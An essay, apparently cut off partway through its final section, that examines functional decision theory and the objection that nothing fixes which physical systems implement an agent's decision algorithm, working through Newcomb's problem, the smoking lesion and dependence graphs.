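# How an Agent's World Model Identifies the Instances of Its Decision Algorithm

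## Functional decision theory and the objection that nothing fixes which algorithm a system runs

According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of the mathematical function that her reasoning computes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, the two dominant accounts in academic decision theory. Its distinctive advice concerns cases where another system, such as a twin or a predictor's simulation, reasons as the agent does. Applying it therefore requires knowing which physical systems compute the agent's function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that there is no fact about which systems do, and that FDT therefore gives no definite advice even in the cases that motivate it.

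### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if he predicted that she would take only box B. The contents of both boxes are fixed before she chooses.

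Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the outcome the agent would expect if she learned that she had done them. Learning that she had one-boxed would make her 99% confident that box B was full, so her expected payoff would be $990,000. Learning that she had two-boxed would make her 99% confident that it was empty, so her expected payoff would be $11,000. She therefore takes one box. EDT counts every correlation between an act and the rest of the world, which causes a problem in a case called the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion both makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer. On the standard formulation, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though giving up does nothing to remove it.

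Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes. The agent's choice cannot change what is in box B. However likely she thinks it is that the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so she takes both. In the lesion case she smokes. The drawback is that a competent predictor can follow the same reasoning in advance, so CDT agents typically get only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

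Under FDT, the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Her decision function is the mathematical function from her information to her choice, and her act is its output. In Newcomb's problem, she compares a scenario in which this function outputs "one-box" with one in which it outputs "two-box". The predictor computed the output of the same function before filling the boxes, so his prediction differs between the two scenarios. Her expected payoffs are therefore the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The presence of the lesion doesn't depend on the function's output, so it is the same whether the function outputs "smoke" or "don't smoke", and she may as well smoke.

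### One function in several places

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows the idea without a predictor. Two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because her act has no effect in the other room. An FDT agent regards the two of them as carrying out a single course of reasoning, with the same result in both rooms, so she cooperates.

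Yudkowsky and Soares explain the connection with two working pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Asked for 6288 + 1048, both will show 7336, and someone who sees one display can be fairly sure of the other. The calculators do not affect each other, but both outputs depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two systems have it when they compute the same or related functions, so that if one's output were different, the other's would be too. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a mere correlation, since buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. A physical system that computes the agent's decision function is an instance of that function, and the usual examples are copies, twins and simulations.

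The predictor fits this picture less well than the twin does. Yudkowsky and Soares say that he need not literally compute the agent's function, but that he has an accurate mental representation of it, so she "in effect" has a twin in his head. If his model is imperfect, his prediction still depends on her function, but more weakly. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations ultimately are, and they leave aside how an agent identifies the things that depend on her function.

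FDT has another gap, which is easily confused with this one. A function that outputs "one-box" on a given input does so of mathematical necessity, so an agent who imagines it outputting "two-box" is imagining the impossible. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out probabilities under such a supposition (*On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on their paper). They acknowledge this as an open problem. Someone who solved it, and could say exactly what follows when a function's output changes, would still need to know which physical systems the change would affect.

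### Implementation, and why mappings come cheaply

In mathematics, a computation is abstract. It consists of a set of states and rules for moving from one to the next. A physical system, such as a calculator, implements a computation when it carries that computation out. The simplest account of implementation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to papers Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s, requires only an implementation mapping, a rule that assigns the system's physical states to states, inputs and outputs of the computation. The mapping must preserve transitions, so if the computation goes from one state to another, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to the first, it must pass into one that maps to the second.

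Mappings from physical states to computational states are easy to find. A rock in the morning sun warms through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we read T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock has computed 0101, just as a circuit does that keeps inverting its last output. Putnam (1988) argued that every sufficiently complex physical system implements every computation in a broad class. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same form as the program. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. The deeper problem, in his view, was that a physical state is a 0 or a 1 only for someone who treats it as one, whereas an object's mass doesn't depend on an observer. Later theories try to restrict the mappings,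 usually by requiring the physical transitions to be causal or to hold in counterfactual cases too. Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, argues that objections like Searle's fail once a system's causal structure has to mirror the computation's formal structure.

Searle's address lists basic questions on which he found little agreement among people who work with computers, including "Under what physical conditions exactly are two systems implementing the same program?" Whether an FDT agent gets the million dollars in Newcomb's problem may depend on the answer.

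### The two calculators

MacAskill's argument starts from two calculators, an ordinary one and one from a foreign country. They are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign when the ordinary one would not, and omits it when the ordinary one would show it. Given Yudkowsky and Soares's sum, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm seems to depend on what the minus sign means abroad. If it means what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the two numbers and reports the negative of the result, which is a different algorithm. If people there instead put the sign before positive numbers and leave negative numbers unmarked, both calculators do plain addition and differ only in notation. Opening the foreign calculator would not settle the question, because its wiring is the same in either case. MacAskill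 concludes that there are just two physical processes, and no deeper fact about whether they are "really" running the same algorithm.

MacAskill then makes a general claim, which he presents as his own view ("it seems to me"), that no physical process implements one particular algorithm until someone interprets its inputs and outputs. This is implementation indeterminacy. The calculators show that the meaning of a mark on a display depends on the people who use it, which few would deny. But the general claim covers everything that computes, including whatever happens between input and output, so the calculators alone don't establish it.

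Suppose MacAskill is right, and take the version of Newcomb's problem that ought to suit FDT best, in which the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent. On one reading of the simulation's states and outputs, it computes the agent's decision function. She must then imagine its result changing along with her own, and one-boxing comes out ahead, $990,000 to $11,000. On another reading, like the one that made the foreign calculator a negating machine, it computes some other function. Its agreement with her is then only a correlation, which FDT ignores. FDT otherwise gives the same answer as CDT, so the contents of box B stay the same in both scenarios she imagines, and two-boxing wins by $1,000. The physical process is the same on both readings. MacAskill calls the choice between them "fundamentally arbitrary", and if it is, the act that FDT recommends is arbitrary too.

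Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a predictor who only represents the agent's function, or represents it imperfectly. MacAskill believes, as he notes in a parenthesis, that the same problem affects any account of when two processes run *similar* algorithms, and any account of when one process's output subjunctively depends on that of a process running a different algorithm.

### An economy that runs the agent's algorithm

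An unfriendly reading could thus leave the agent with no instances outside her own head. MacAskill also worries that she might have far too many. He says FDT's defenders could best respond with a convincing theory of when two physical processes run the same algorithm, provided that it gave the answers they want. But almost all accounts of physical computation rely on mappings, and a system usually admits many mappings, so on these accounts a great many systems run a great many algorithms at once.

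His example is the US economy. Suppose the physical process underlying some aspect of it happens to have the same structure as the agent's decision function. On the liberal account, that process is also an instance of the function. So when she imagines her function outputting "two-box", she has to imagine that aspect of the economy going differently, as well as the predictor leaving box B empty. The economic difference could easily be worth more than anything in the boxes, so it could determine which option the theory recommends, although it plainly has nothing to do with her choice. This could happen even if nobody in the economy were predicting her choice or had heard of her.

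This is Putnam's and Searle's worry applied to a decision problem, and it is the part of MacAskill's case where a stricter theory of implementation helps most. On the causal and counterfactual accounts, the warming rock does not implement its circuit, because the sun drives the temperature up and the rock's being at T does nothing to bring about T+1. An accidental match between a market and a decision function might fail the same test. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that every physical system still performs at least some computations under these accounts, so a restriction has to exclude the right ones. Stricter rules about causes also don't obviously settle whether a minus sign is part of an algorithm or part of its notation, so a defender needs a reason to discount differences of labelling. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, conceded in his comments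 on MacAskill's critique that the abundance of algorithms is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account.

MacAskill allows that very major work might produce a version of FDT without these defects, but he doubts that the work would be worth doing, for reasons unrelated to implementation.

### "Same" and "similar" without a criterion

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog essay of June 2026, was still making the objection seven years later. It repeats the calculator example at length and concludes, more harshly, that FDT "doesn't say anything". Its main addition concerns similarity, which MacAskill had mentioned only in a parenthesis. A predictor will hardly ever run an exact replica of the agent, so the agent needs to know whether a *different* function would have had a different output if hers had. The essay asks this about a brother, an almost exact copy,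 and two neighbouring versions of the AI model Claude, and sees no way to answer it in any of these cases.

The essay argues that correlation, though it looks like the natural measure of similarity, would undo the distinction between predictors and lesions. The test would be how likely the other system is to output "one-box", given that the agent's own function does. Imagine a gene that tends to go with two-boxing, and a predictor who looks only at whether people carry it. If the agent learned that her function outputs "one-box", she would think it likelier that she lacks the gene and that the million is there. By the correlation test she should therefore one-box, yet FDT is supposed to treat such a gene as it treats the lesion. Counting only correlations between algorithms doesn't help. Suppose that a mechanism checks for the lesion and, when it finds one, damages the person's health and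 strengthens the urge to smoke. That mechanism runs an algorithm whose output correlates with the smoker's decision, so the agent would again give up smoking for no benefit. According to the essay, FDT needs a measure of similarity that ignores irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make the same sort of jokes, but that isn't the degree of correlation between their decisions. The author suspects that no such measure exists, except for outputs that correlate perfectly.

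The essay mostly follows MacAskill on sameness, but adds that one can't simply check whether two systems always give the same output, because FDT distinguishes shared algorithms from mere correlations. This point is weaker than the one about similarity. Two systems that would agree on every possible input do compute the same function, in the ordinary mathematical sense, whereas a mere correlation would break down on inputs that never came up. But one can say that two systems agree on every input only after deciding how to read their inputs and outputs, and the calculator example was meant to put that reading in doubt.

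The author also describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player, psychologically identical to the agent until that moment, defects. If the agent defects too, the two appear to run the same algorithm, so under FDT she should cooperate. If she cooperates, their algorithms differ, so she should defect. The author stipulates that she isn't reacting to the other's move, and asks only what she has most objective reason to do. The reasoning is circular because the two choices determine whether the algorithms count as the same. A criterion that could be applied before the choices would remove the circularity, but the author objects that nobody has one.

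The missing measure of similarity matters more for some payoffs than for others. With the usual $1,000,000 in the predictor's box and a sure $1,000, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the agent's output would shift the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. Almost any rough notion of similarity would give a shift that large. The essay uses a version with only $2,000 in the predictor's box, where the shift must exceed fifty percentage points, so a vague measure can leave the verdict open. The claim that FDT gives no verdict whenever the predictor's copy is inexact is therefore too strong if the only problem is imprecision. It would be fair if no fact settled whether the prediction depends on the agent's function at all, but that requires implementation indeterminacy or something like it.

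Some defenders reply that FDT doesn't need a fact that fixes which algorithm a system runs. Demski suggested that logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be different if a function had another output, can be "thought of as subjective objects", much as a Bayesian thinks of probabilities. On this model-relative reply, the agent's world model, meaning her probabilities and her beliefs about what depends on what, determines which systems count as her instances when she decides.

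## Where an agent's model of the world enters the decision rule

The agent's world model has been part of FDT's formal rule from the beginning, so the model-relative reply is not an emergency repair. Yudkowsky and Soares formally define FDT as a function that takes an agent's beliefs and returns an act. Whatever the agent counts as an instance of her decision function has to enter the calculation through those beliefs.

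EDT, CDT and FDT all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability it would have if she acted that way, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. The theories disagree about how to interpret "if she acted that way". On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an agent keeps a world model, and for each act she makes an altered copy representing the world in which she does it. They call this copy a hypothetical and compare it to notes on scratch paper. She uses it to calculate the act's expected utility, and they don't take it to be a possible world that exists independently of her mind.

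An EDT agent needs only her probabilities to evaluate an act, since she keeps every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. CDT and FDT agents break some of these correlations, so their world models also need to include beliefs about what depends on what.

### The formula and its inputs

Yudkowsky and Soares state the rule as follows:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V\mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a\right)\right)$$

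For each act *a*, an agent who follows this decision rule sets the output of her own decision function to *a* and calculates her expected payoff *V*. She then takes the act with the highest *V*.

*P* stands for the agent's probabilities, which must cover the outputs of mathematical functions as well as ordinary matters, such as whether box B is full. One variable in *P* might stand for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336. Another stands for the output of her own decision function.

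*G* is the agent's dependence graph, in which each variable is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would change the second. A CDT agent's graph has arrows only for causal dependence, while an FDT agent's graph also has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence. For example, an arrow may run from the node for a sum to the display of each working calculator that computes it.

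*x* is what the agent has observed. In the standard Newcomb's problem, box B is opaque, so she observes nothing relevant and *x* can be omitted. In other problems, *x* determines which node an FDT agent sets. When a CDT agent sees something, she revises her probabilities and then evaluates her acts, whereas an FDT agent sets the output of her function *for an agent who has seen that thing*.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the "do" operation for causal graphs. The agent fixes one node at a chosen value, follows the arrows out from it, and recomputes every variable she reaches. All other variables keep their probabilities, including those upstream of the node, so supposing that she smokes doesn't make her think she is more likely to have a lesion that causes smoking. CDT and FDT both use this operation, but a CDT agent sets her physical act, while an FDT agent sets the output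 of the function that produces it.

The formula looks circular because the function's name appears on both sides. On the left, the name refers to the procedure she is carrying out. On the right, with its inputs underlined, it labels a node in her model that represents the procedure's output. She can include this node without knowing the output, just as anyone can write "678 × 987" without knowing the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, which shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

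Only the arrows that lead out of the output node can represent which physical systems compute the agent's function, since none of the three inputs is a list of those systems.

### Newcomb's problem, with the arrow and without it

Yudkowsky and Soares work through Newcomb's problem with an agent named Fiona, who follows the formula exactly. In her graph, arrows run from the output node to her act and to the predictor's prediction. The prediction determines whether box B is full, and her act and the contents of the box determine her payoff. Her model also includes a 99% probability that the prediction is accurate.

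To evaluate one-boxing, she sets the output node to "one-box" and follows the arrows. Her act becomes one-boxing, and the probabilities that the predictor foresaw it and that box B is full both become 0.99. If she sets the node to "two-box" instead, the probability that box B is full drops to 0.01. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box.

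Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that an agent who is nearly certain to one-box could infer that the box is almost certainly full and take both. They answer that, given the structure of the graph, her confidence about the box depends on the output of her function, so when she supposes a different output, she has to recompute the box's contents as well. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a blog post on an earlier theory of the same family, gives the same rule, under which the agent recomputes whatever is downstream of her output even if she already knows how it turned out.

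If we delete the arrow from Fiona's output node to the prediction and leave the rest of her graph unchanged, setting the node to "one-box" or "two-box" no longer affects what is in the box, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares's CDT agent, Carl, makes the same calculation, since his graph has no arrow from his act to the prediction.

The formula therefore represents "the predictor runs my algorithm" only as one arrow in the agent's graph. It has no term for the predictor's circuits or neurons, or for an implementation mapping from their states to states of a computation. Once Fiona has her graph, she can apply the formula without answering MacAskill's question of whether the simulation really computes her function. Yudkowsky and Soares write that *P* and *G* "describe an agent's models of what situation they are facing", rather than the situation itself. A companion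 paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), similarly describes the graph as one that "encodes the agent's views on subjunctive dependence".

The difference between the predictor and the smoking lesion also depends on the arrows in the agent's graph. Carl can reuse his Newcomb graph for the lesion case by relabelling "predisposition" as "lesion" and "prediction" as "cancer". Fiona can't, because her graphs have an arrow from her output to the prediction but none from her output to the cancer. FDT's claim to get both cases right depends on her drawing the graphs this way.

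An FDT agent has to judge whether a prediction depends on her decision algorithm's output from how she thinks the predictor makes it, because his success rate doesn't settle the question. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes, and that a predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows his method sees that his prediction doesn't depend on her output, so she takes both boxes. If 99% of people with other eye colours take one box, this predictor is right 99% of the time, the same as the predictor in the standard problem.

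### Why a model needs a node for a computation's output

Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which set out the forerunner of FDT, that a model of the physical world should contain nodes for the results of abstract computations, because a reasoner whose model lacks them would make plainly bad predictions.

He puts one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune. Both will compute 678 × 987 at the same moment, too far apart for light to carry a signal between them in time. Beforehand you inspect both, transistor by transistor, and confirm that each will multiply those two numbers. You don't do the multiplication yourself, but someone trustworthy tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. You should be 50% confident that the Mongolian calculator will show 669186 and equally confident about the one on Neptune, but practically certain that the two will agree.

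A causal graph whose nodes are all physical can't represent this state of mind. Such graphs obey the Markov condition, which here means that if neither calculator influences the other, and you know the complete physical state that will produce each display, then learning one display gives you no further information about the other. The calculators do have common causes, such as the factory that made them, and those would explain a correlation for someone who hadn't looked inside. But you have looked, so knowing about the factory adds nothing, and the graph treats the displays as independent. It assigns a 25% probability to both showing 669186, where you would assign 50%, and a 50% probability to their disagreeing.

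Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with two bets. One ticket pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 *and* Neptune shows 669168. On the purely physical graph it has a 25% chance of winning, so it is worth $25, but no sensible person would pay ten cents for it. Another ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 *or* Neptune shows 669168. On the physical graph it has a 75% chance of winning and is worth about $1.58, so an agent using that graph would turn it down. But if the calculators work, the ticket always wins, because one of the two screens will show the number it needs whichever answer is right.

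He fixes this by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with arrows to both screens. Each of the two candidate answers has probability 1/2, and both screens show whichever one is the node's value. You learn that value indirectly, by watching a physical process that you trust to match it. For example, if you did the multiplication on your own calculator, you would know what both distant screens will show.

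Dice rolls don't need a node of this kind, because if you knew everything about the physical set-up of two separate rolls, neither would tell you anything more about the other. Uncertainty about a computation, however, concerns the consequences of things you already believe. A reasoner who could see every consequence of her beliefs would never be in doubt about 678 × 987 and would not need the node. Yudkowsky accordingly does not claim that computations exist in a realm of their own. He writes, "If you want objective reality, look at Feynman diagrams, not decision diagrams", referring to the diagrams physicists use for interactions between particles.

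He then applies the idea to decisions. Andy is an agent whose hardware permits exact copying. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy him and his surroundings, run the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fill box B according to what the copy chooses. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. An onlooker who knew Andy's exact state at 7 a.m., but couldn't work out what he would decide, would still expect him and his copy to decide alike. So the onlooker's graph needs a node for the result of Andy's deliberation, with arrows to both choices.

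Yudkowsky sees no reason for Andy to use a different graph when he thinks about himself. He describes Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games and can tell from each player's choice what box B will contain. When his own turn comes, Bob treats his choice as unconnected to the box's contents. He thereby imagines a world in which the same computation gives different results in two places, which he would never imagine of two calculators. Yudkowsky notes that the graph only describes what Andy should believe, and that the rule that he should choose by setting the output node is a further step.

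The calculator argument shows convincingly that anyone who has to bet on an unfinished sum needs something like the extra node. It doesn't establish which physical things to connect to that node, because it assumes you have already inspected both machines and concluded that they are multiplying. Hardly anyone would doubt that conclusion about calculators. But MacAskill denies that inspection could settle what a machine is computing without someone's interpretation of its inputs and outputs, and the argument doesn't answer that objection.

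Predictors that don't run an exact copy of Andy's reasoning are harder to represent. If a predictor uses a shortcut that provably gives the same answer, a single node can still stand for both. Yudkowsky compares this to the young Gauss summing the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the predictor is only very reliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's node to an ordinary node for the prediction and attaches a probability that the two match. He points the arrow that way because changing Andy's computation would lead the predictor to change his simulation, but changing the simulation would not affect Andy's choice. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and doubts that such diagrams suit uncertainty about related mathematical propositions. The same doubt applies to Fiona's 99% arrow, which also points to an imperfect prediction.

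### An agent who is unsure about the arrow

Fiona's graph simply includes the arrow to the prediction. A more realistic agent might be unsure whether it belongs there, since the predictor might simulate her or might only look at her eyes. Let *q* be her credence (degree of confidence) that the prediction depends on the output of her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares don't apply their formula to this agent, so the calculation below extends it.

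The theory can accommodate this extension because Levinstein and Soares already state it in terms of credences over "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies what would happen under each possible output of the agent's algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares also include one kind of uncertainty about dependence in their treatment of the smoking lesion. The lesion changes how much Fiona likes smoking, which changes the function she computes, and she can't tell whether she has it. Her graph contains nodes for the outputs of two functions, and the lesion is a switch that determines which one controls her act. Smoking is worth an extra $1,000 to her only if the function whose output she is setting controls her act, so the expected advantage of smoking is $1,000 times the probability of the lesion. A similar switch, set to "the prediction depends on my output" with probability *q*, can represent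 the doubtful arrow in Newcomb's problem.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek thinks that people are normally unsure which function represents their decision-making, because few have the introspective access to tell. He argues that their expected-utility calculations have to reflect this uncertainty.

Suppose, then, that the predictor is 99% accurate if his prediction depends on her output. If it doesn't, box B is full with some probability *b* that is the same whatever she chooses. Write *M* for the amount he may have put in the box. Her expected payoffs in dollars are:

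$$\text{one-boxing: } 0.99\,qM + (1-q)\,bM$$

$$\text{two-boxing: } 0.01\,qM + (1-q)\,bM + 1000$$

The terms with *b* are the same in both lines and cancel, so she needs no opinion about how likely the box is to be full if its contents don't depend on her. One-boxing is better when

$$0.98\,qM > 1000, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{1000}{0.98\,M}$$

With the usual $1,000,000 in the box, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 980,000, or about 0.001. With $2,000, it is 1,000 ÷ 1,960, or about 0.51. The table shows the expected gain from one-boxing over two-boxing for several values of *q*.

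| Credence *q* | Box B may hold $1,000,000 | Box B may hold $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.01 | +$8,800 | −$980 |
| 0.4 | +$391,000 | −$216 |
| 0.6 | +$587,000 | +$176 |
| 1 | +$979,000 | +$960 |

With a million at stake, an agent can be sure that she should take one box even if she can't say whether her credence in dependence is nearer 5% or 95%. Two-boxing is better only if she is more than 99.8% confident that there is no dependence. The twin prisoner's dilemma is nearly the same. If she has credence *q* that her twin's choice depends on hers, and that choice is otherwise fixed independently, cooperating is better whenever *q* exceeds 0.001.

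In the $2,000 version, two agents with the same evidence should act differently if one puts *q* at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. Choosing wrongly in that range costs little, though. An agent who one-boxes at 0.4 gives up $216 in expectation.

The low threshold also has a drawback, because the large prize that makes one-boxing so robust magnifies the effect of any small credence in a dependence that doesn't exist. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Of people with the lesion, 99% get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Suppose an agent gives some credence to the idea that having the lesion depends on her function's output, so that people whose function outputs "smoke" have it and the others don't. By the same calculation as before, she should give up smoking if that credence is above about 0.001.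 FDT therefore advises her to smoke only if she is at least about 99.9% sure that this dependence doesn't exist. For an ordinary lesion she may well be that sure, since nothing about it resembles a calculation of what she will decide.

The calculation assumes that *q* is the agent's credence about some fact. There clearly is such a fact when she is unsure whether the predictor simulates her or checks her eyes. It's less clear that there is one when she knows exactly what he does and is unsure whether it amounts to computing her function, because on MacAskill's view there is no fact to be uncertain about.

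### The source of the graph

The graph is an input to FDT, and the formula doesn't specify how an agent obtains it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl had explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this task "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", and they don't claim to know whether anyone can solve it satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. Their conclusion lists it first among the questions that the theory raises.

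Levinstein and Soares concede that they have no full theory of similarity between algorithms, but add that in the problems they discuss it is clear what depends on what. It is clear largely because the person who writes the problem states or implies the dependencies. A reader of Newcomb's problem is told that the predictor is reliable and is expected to infer that he reasons about the agent. An agent outside a thought experiment has to work out the dependency graph herself.

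Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but he thinks the problem of counterpossible suppositions can be solved. Even so, he found no established method for discovering such dependencies. He suggests that artificial agents might use ordinary machine learning to learn which graphs bring them the highest utility across a range of typical situations, though he would prefer an account of how an agent should assess the probability that a given dependence holds.

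The model-relative reply faces a further difficulty if it is meant to do more than describe the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their rule works if the graph *accurately* describes how a change in one variable would affect the others, and they test their agents only on problems that the agents' models portray correctly. They remark that an agent who believes she is playing checkers when she is playing chess reveals little about her skill at making decisions. Accuracy is easy to understand where the graph concerns eye colour or the money in a box. But if there is no fact about whether a predictor's simulation computes Fiona's function, it is hard to see what would make the arrow in her graph accurate, or what mistake she would make by leaving it out.

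## What it could mean for the agent's model to settle the question

Suppose Fiona has inspected the predictor's simulation transistor by transistor, so she has no ordinary questions left about it. She still has to decide whether her graph should contain an arrow from her output to the prediction. The claim that her own world model settles this could mean three different things.

On the epistemic reading, there is a fact about whether the simulation computes her decision function, and her model contains her credence in it. The model settles the question only in the sense that she has to act on that credence. On the constitutive reading, there is no such fact. For the purpose of deciding, the simulation is an instance of her function because she models it as one, just as a pebble is a rook in a game of chess if the players treat it as one. On the deflationary reading, she only needs beliefs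 about what would vary with her choice, and the arrows in her graph express those beliefs directly. She needn't ask whether the simulation runs the same algorithm as she does.

### Where the defenders stand

Defenders of FDT rarely stick to one of these readings. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski treats logical counterfactuals as subjective, but he also wants a fact about which algorithm a process implements. He writes that he is happy for FDT to need one, partly because "I think I need such a fact anyway".

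Demski gives two reasons. One is anthropic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which of several observers one is. If a predictor simulates an agent in enough detail, the agent may wonder whether she is the simulation, and the question makes little sense unless the simulation runs the same computation she does. The other reason is the computationalist view of the mind. Demski thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are going on in it, and that view requires that there be a fact about which computations are going on.

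His two statements are compatible, because a physical fact might tie the simulation to Fiona's function while leaving her some latitude about what would follow if that function had a different output. But then the subjective part of his view answers the complaint about impossible suppositions, while his answer to the complaint about implementation depends on there being such a fact. His reasons for wanting the fact don't show that it exists. Searle, who thought that computation depends on an observer, was content to give up the computationalist view of the mind.

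Levinstein and Soares come closest to the deflationary reading in a variant of Death in Damascus. In the original case, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you die if you and Death end up in the same city. Death predicts perfectly and chose his city yesterday. An FDT agent stays, because she expects to die either way and staying saves the dollar. In the variant, Death knows nothing about how you reason and looks up your location in an appointment book. Levinstein and Soares write that if you think the book is reliable, its entry "depends, in your view, on how your decision procedure behaves". They don't ask whether the book computes anything. But they also write that your decision procedure "is not local to your own mind", and that rationality requires taking this *fact* into account, which suggests the epistemic reading.

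Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and edited Levinstein and Soares's paper, also mixes the two. In the discussion under MacAskill's critique, Vaniver says that a simulation is just a realistic way to bring about "an actual dependence" between the decision and the prediction. Vaniver adds that FDT can handle other ways too, and that the only difficulty is turning a problem's English description into the dependence graph. The word "actual" implies that the agent can get the graph wrong. But Vaniver also tests whether an FDT agent would one-box by asking what she *thinks* is downstream of her decision.

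### Uncertainty about a fact

The epistemic reading preserves the earlier calculation, in which Fiona one-boxes if her credence *q* in the dependence exceeds about 0.001. It also lets her act before philosophers settle what counts as implementation. She can divide her credence between Chalmers's theory of implementation and its rivals, work out what each implies about the simulation, and average the results, weighted by her credence in each theory.

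MacAskill objects that there is nothing here to have a credence in. After her inspection, Fiona is like someone who knows everything about a moderately wealthy man's income, assets and debts, and is asked whether he is rich. Epistemic theorists of vagueness say that even this question has a factual answer, which we can never know. Hartry Field finds this "beyond belief". In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), he argues that it blurs the difference between questions whose answers we can't discover and questions that have no answer. Physicists need that difference. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. What happens deep inside a black hole may be an undiscoverable fact, but it is hard to believe that whether the man is rich is a fact of that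 kind.

A defender who keeps the epistemic reading could accept a hidden fact about implementation, which would be at least as hard to believe. Otherwise she needs the theory MacAskill asked for, on which the answer follows from what Fiona saw when she inspected the machine. If the defender has that theory, it settles the question, and Fiona's model only contains the conclusion Fiona draws from it.

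### Instances by decree

If Fiona's model made the simulation her instance, no fact could be missing, but she could also never be wrong. Suppose a blue-eyed agent knows that the predictor looks only at eye colour, yet draws an arrow from her output to his prediction. She takes one box and forgoes $1,000 she could have had. On an unrestricted constitutive reading, her arrow is correct because she drew it. A smoker could likewise draw an arrow to her lesion and give up smoking. If agents may draw any arrows they like, the theory alone doesn't determine what they should do.

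The constitutive reading still allows some mistakes. Suppose Ann and Beth, who are similar but not identical, play the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ann models Beth as her instance and cooperates. Beth doesn't model Ann as hers and defects, so Beth gets $1,001,000 and Ann gets nothing. Ann was nearly certain that Beth would cooperate, and that was an ordinary false prediction. But her arrow concerned both what Beth would do if Ann cooperated and what Beth would do if Ann defected. Ann can observe only one of these, so even many false predictions would bear more directly on her probabilities than on her arrow.

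A restricted version is more plausible. The physical facts, together with whatever a theory of implementation can establish, rule out most ways of reading the simulation. If several admissible readings remain, the agent's model selects one.

Field's example from mathematics shows how this could work. The usual axioms of set theory imply that there are uncountably many real numbers, but they leave open which uncountable size. Field thinks that no fact determines which candidate size is correct, because our concept of a set isn't precise enough. We may therefore adopt any of them "without danger of error". Someone who said that the real numbers were countable would still be wrong. Similarly, Fiona could choose between two admissible readings of a simulation without being free to count a lesion as her instance. But this version needs a theory of which readings are admissible. That is less than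 a full account of implementation, but it has to exclude the economy that happens to match her function, which is one of the harder cases.

### Dependence without sameness

The deflationary reading handles the calculators best. One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* replied that the two machines are clearly isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under a one-to-one relabelling, so there is no need to worry about whether they run the "same" algorithm. If Fiona's simulation speaks French, she can compare the case in which she outputs "two-box" and it outputs "deux boîtes" with the case in which she outputs "one-box" and it outputs "une boîte".

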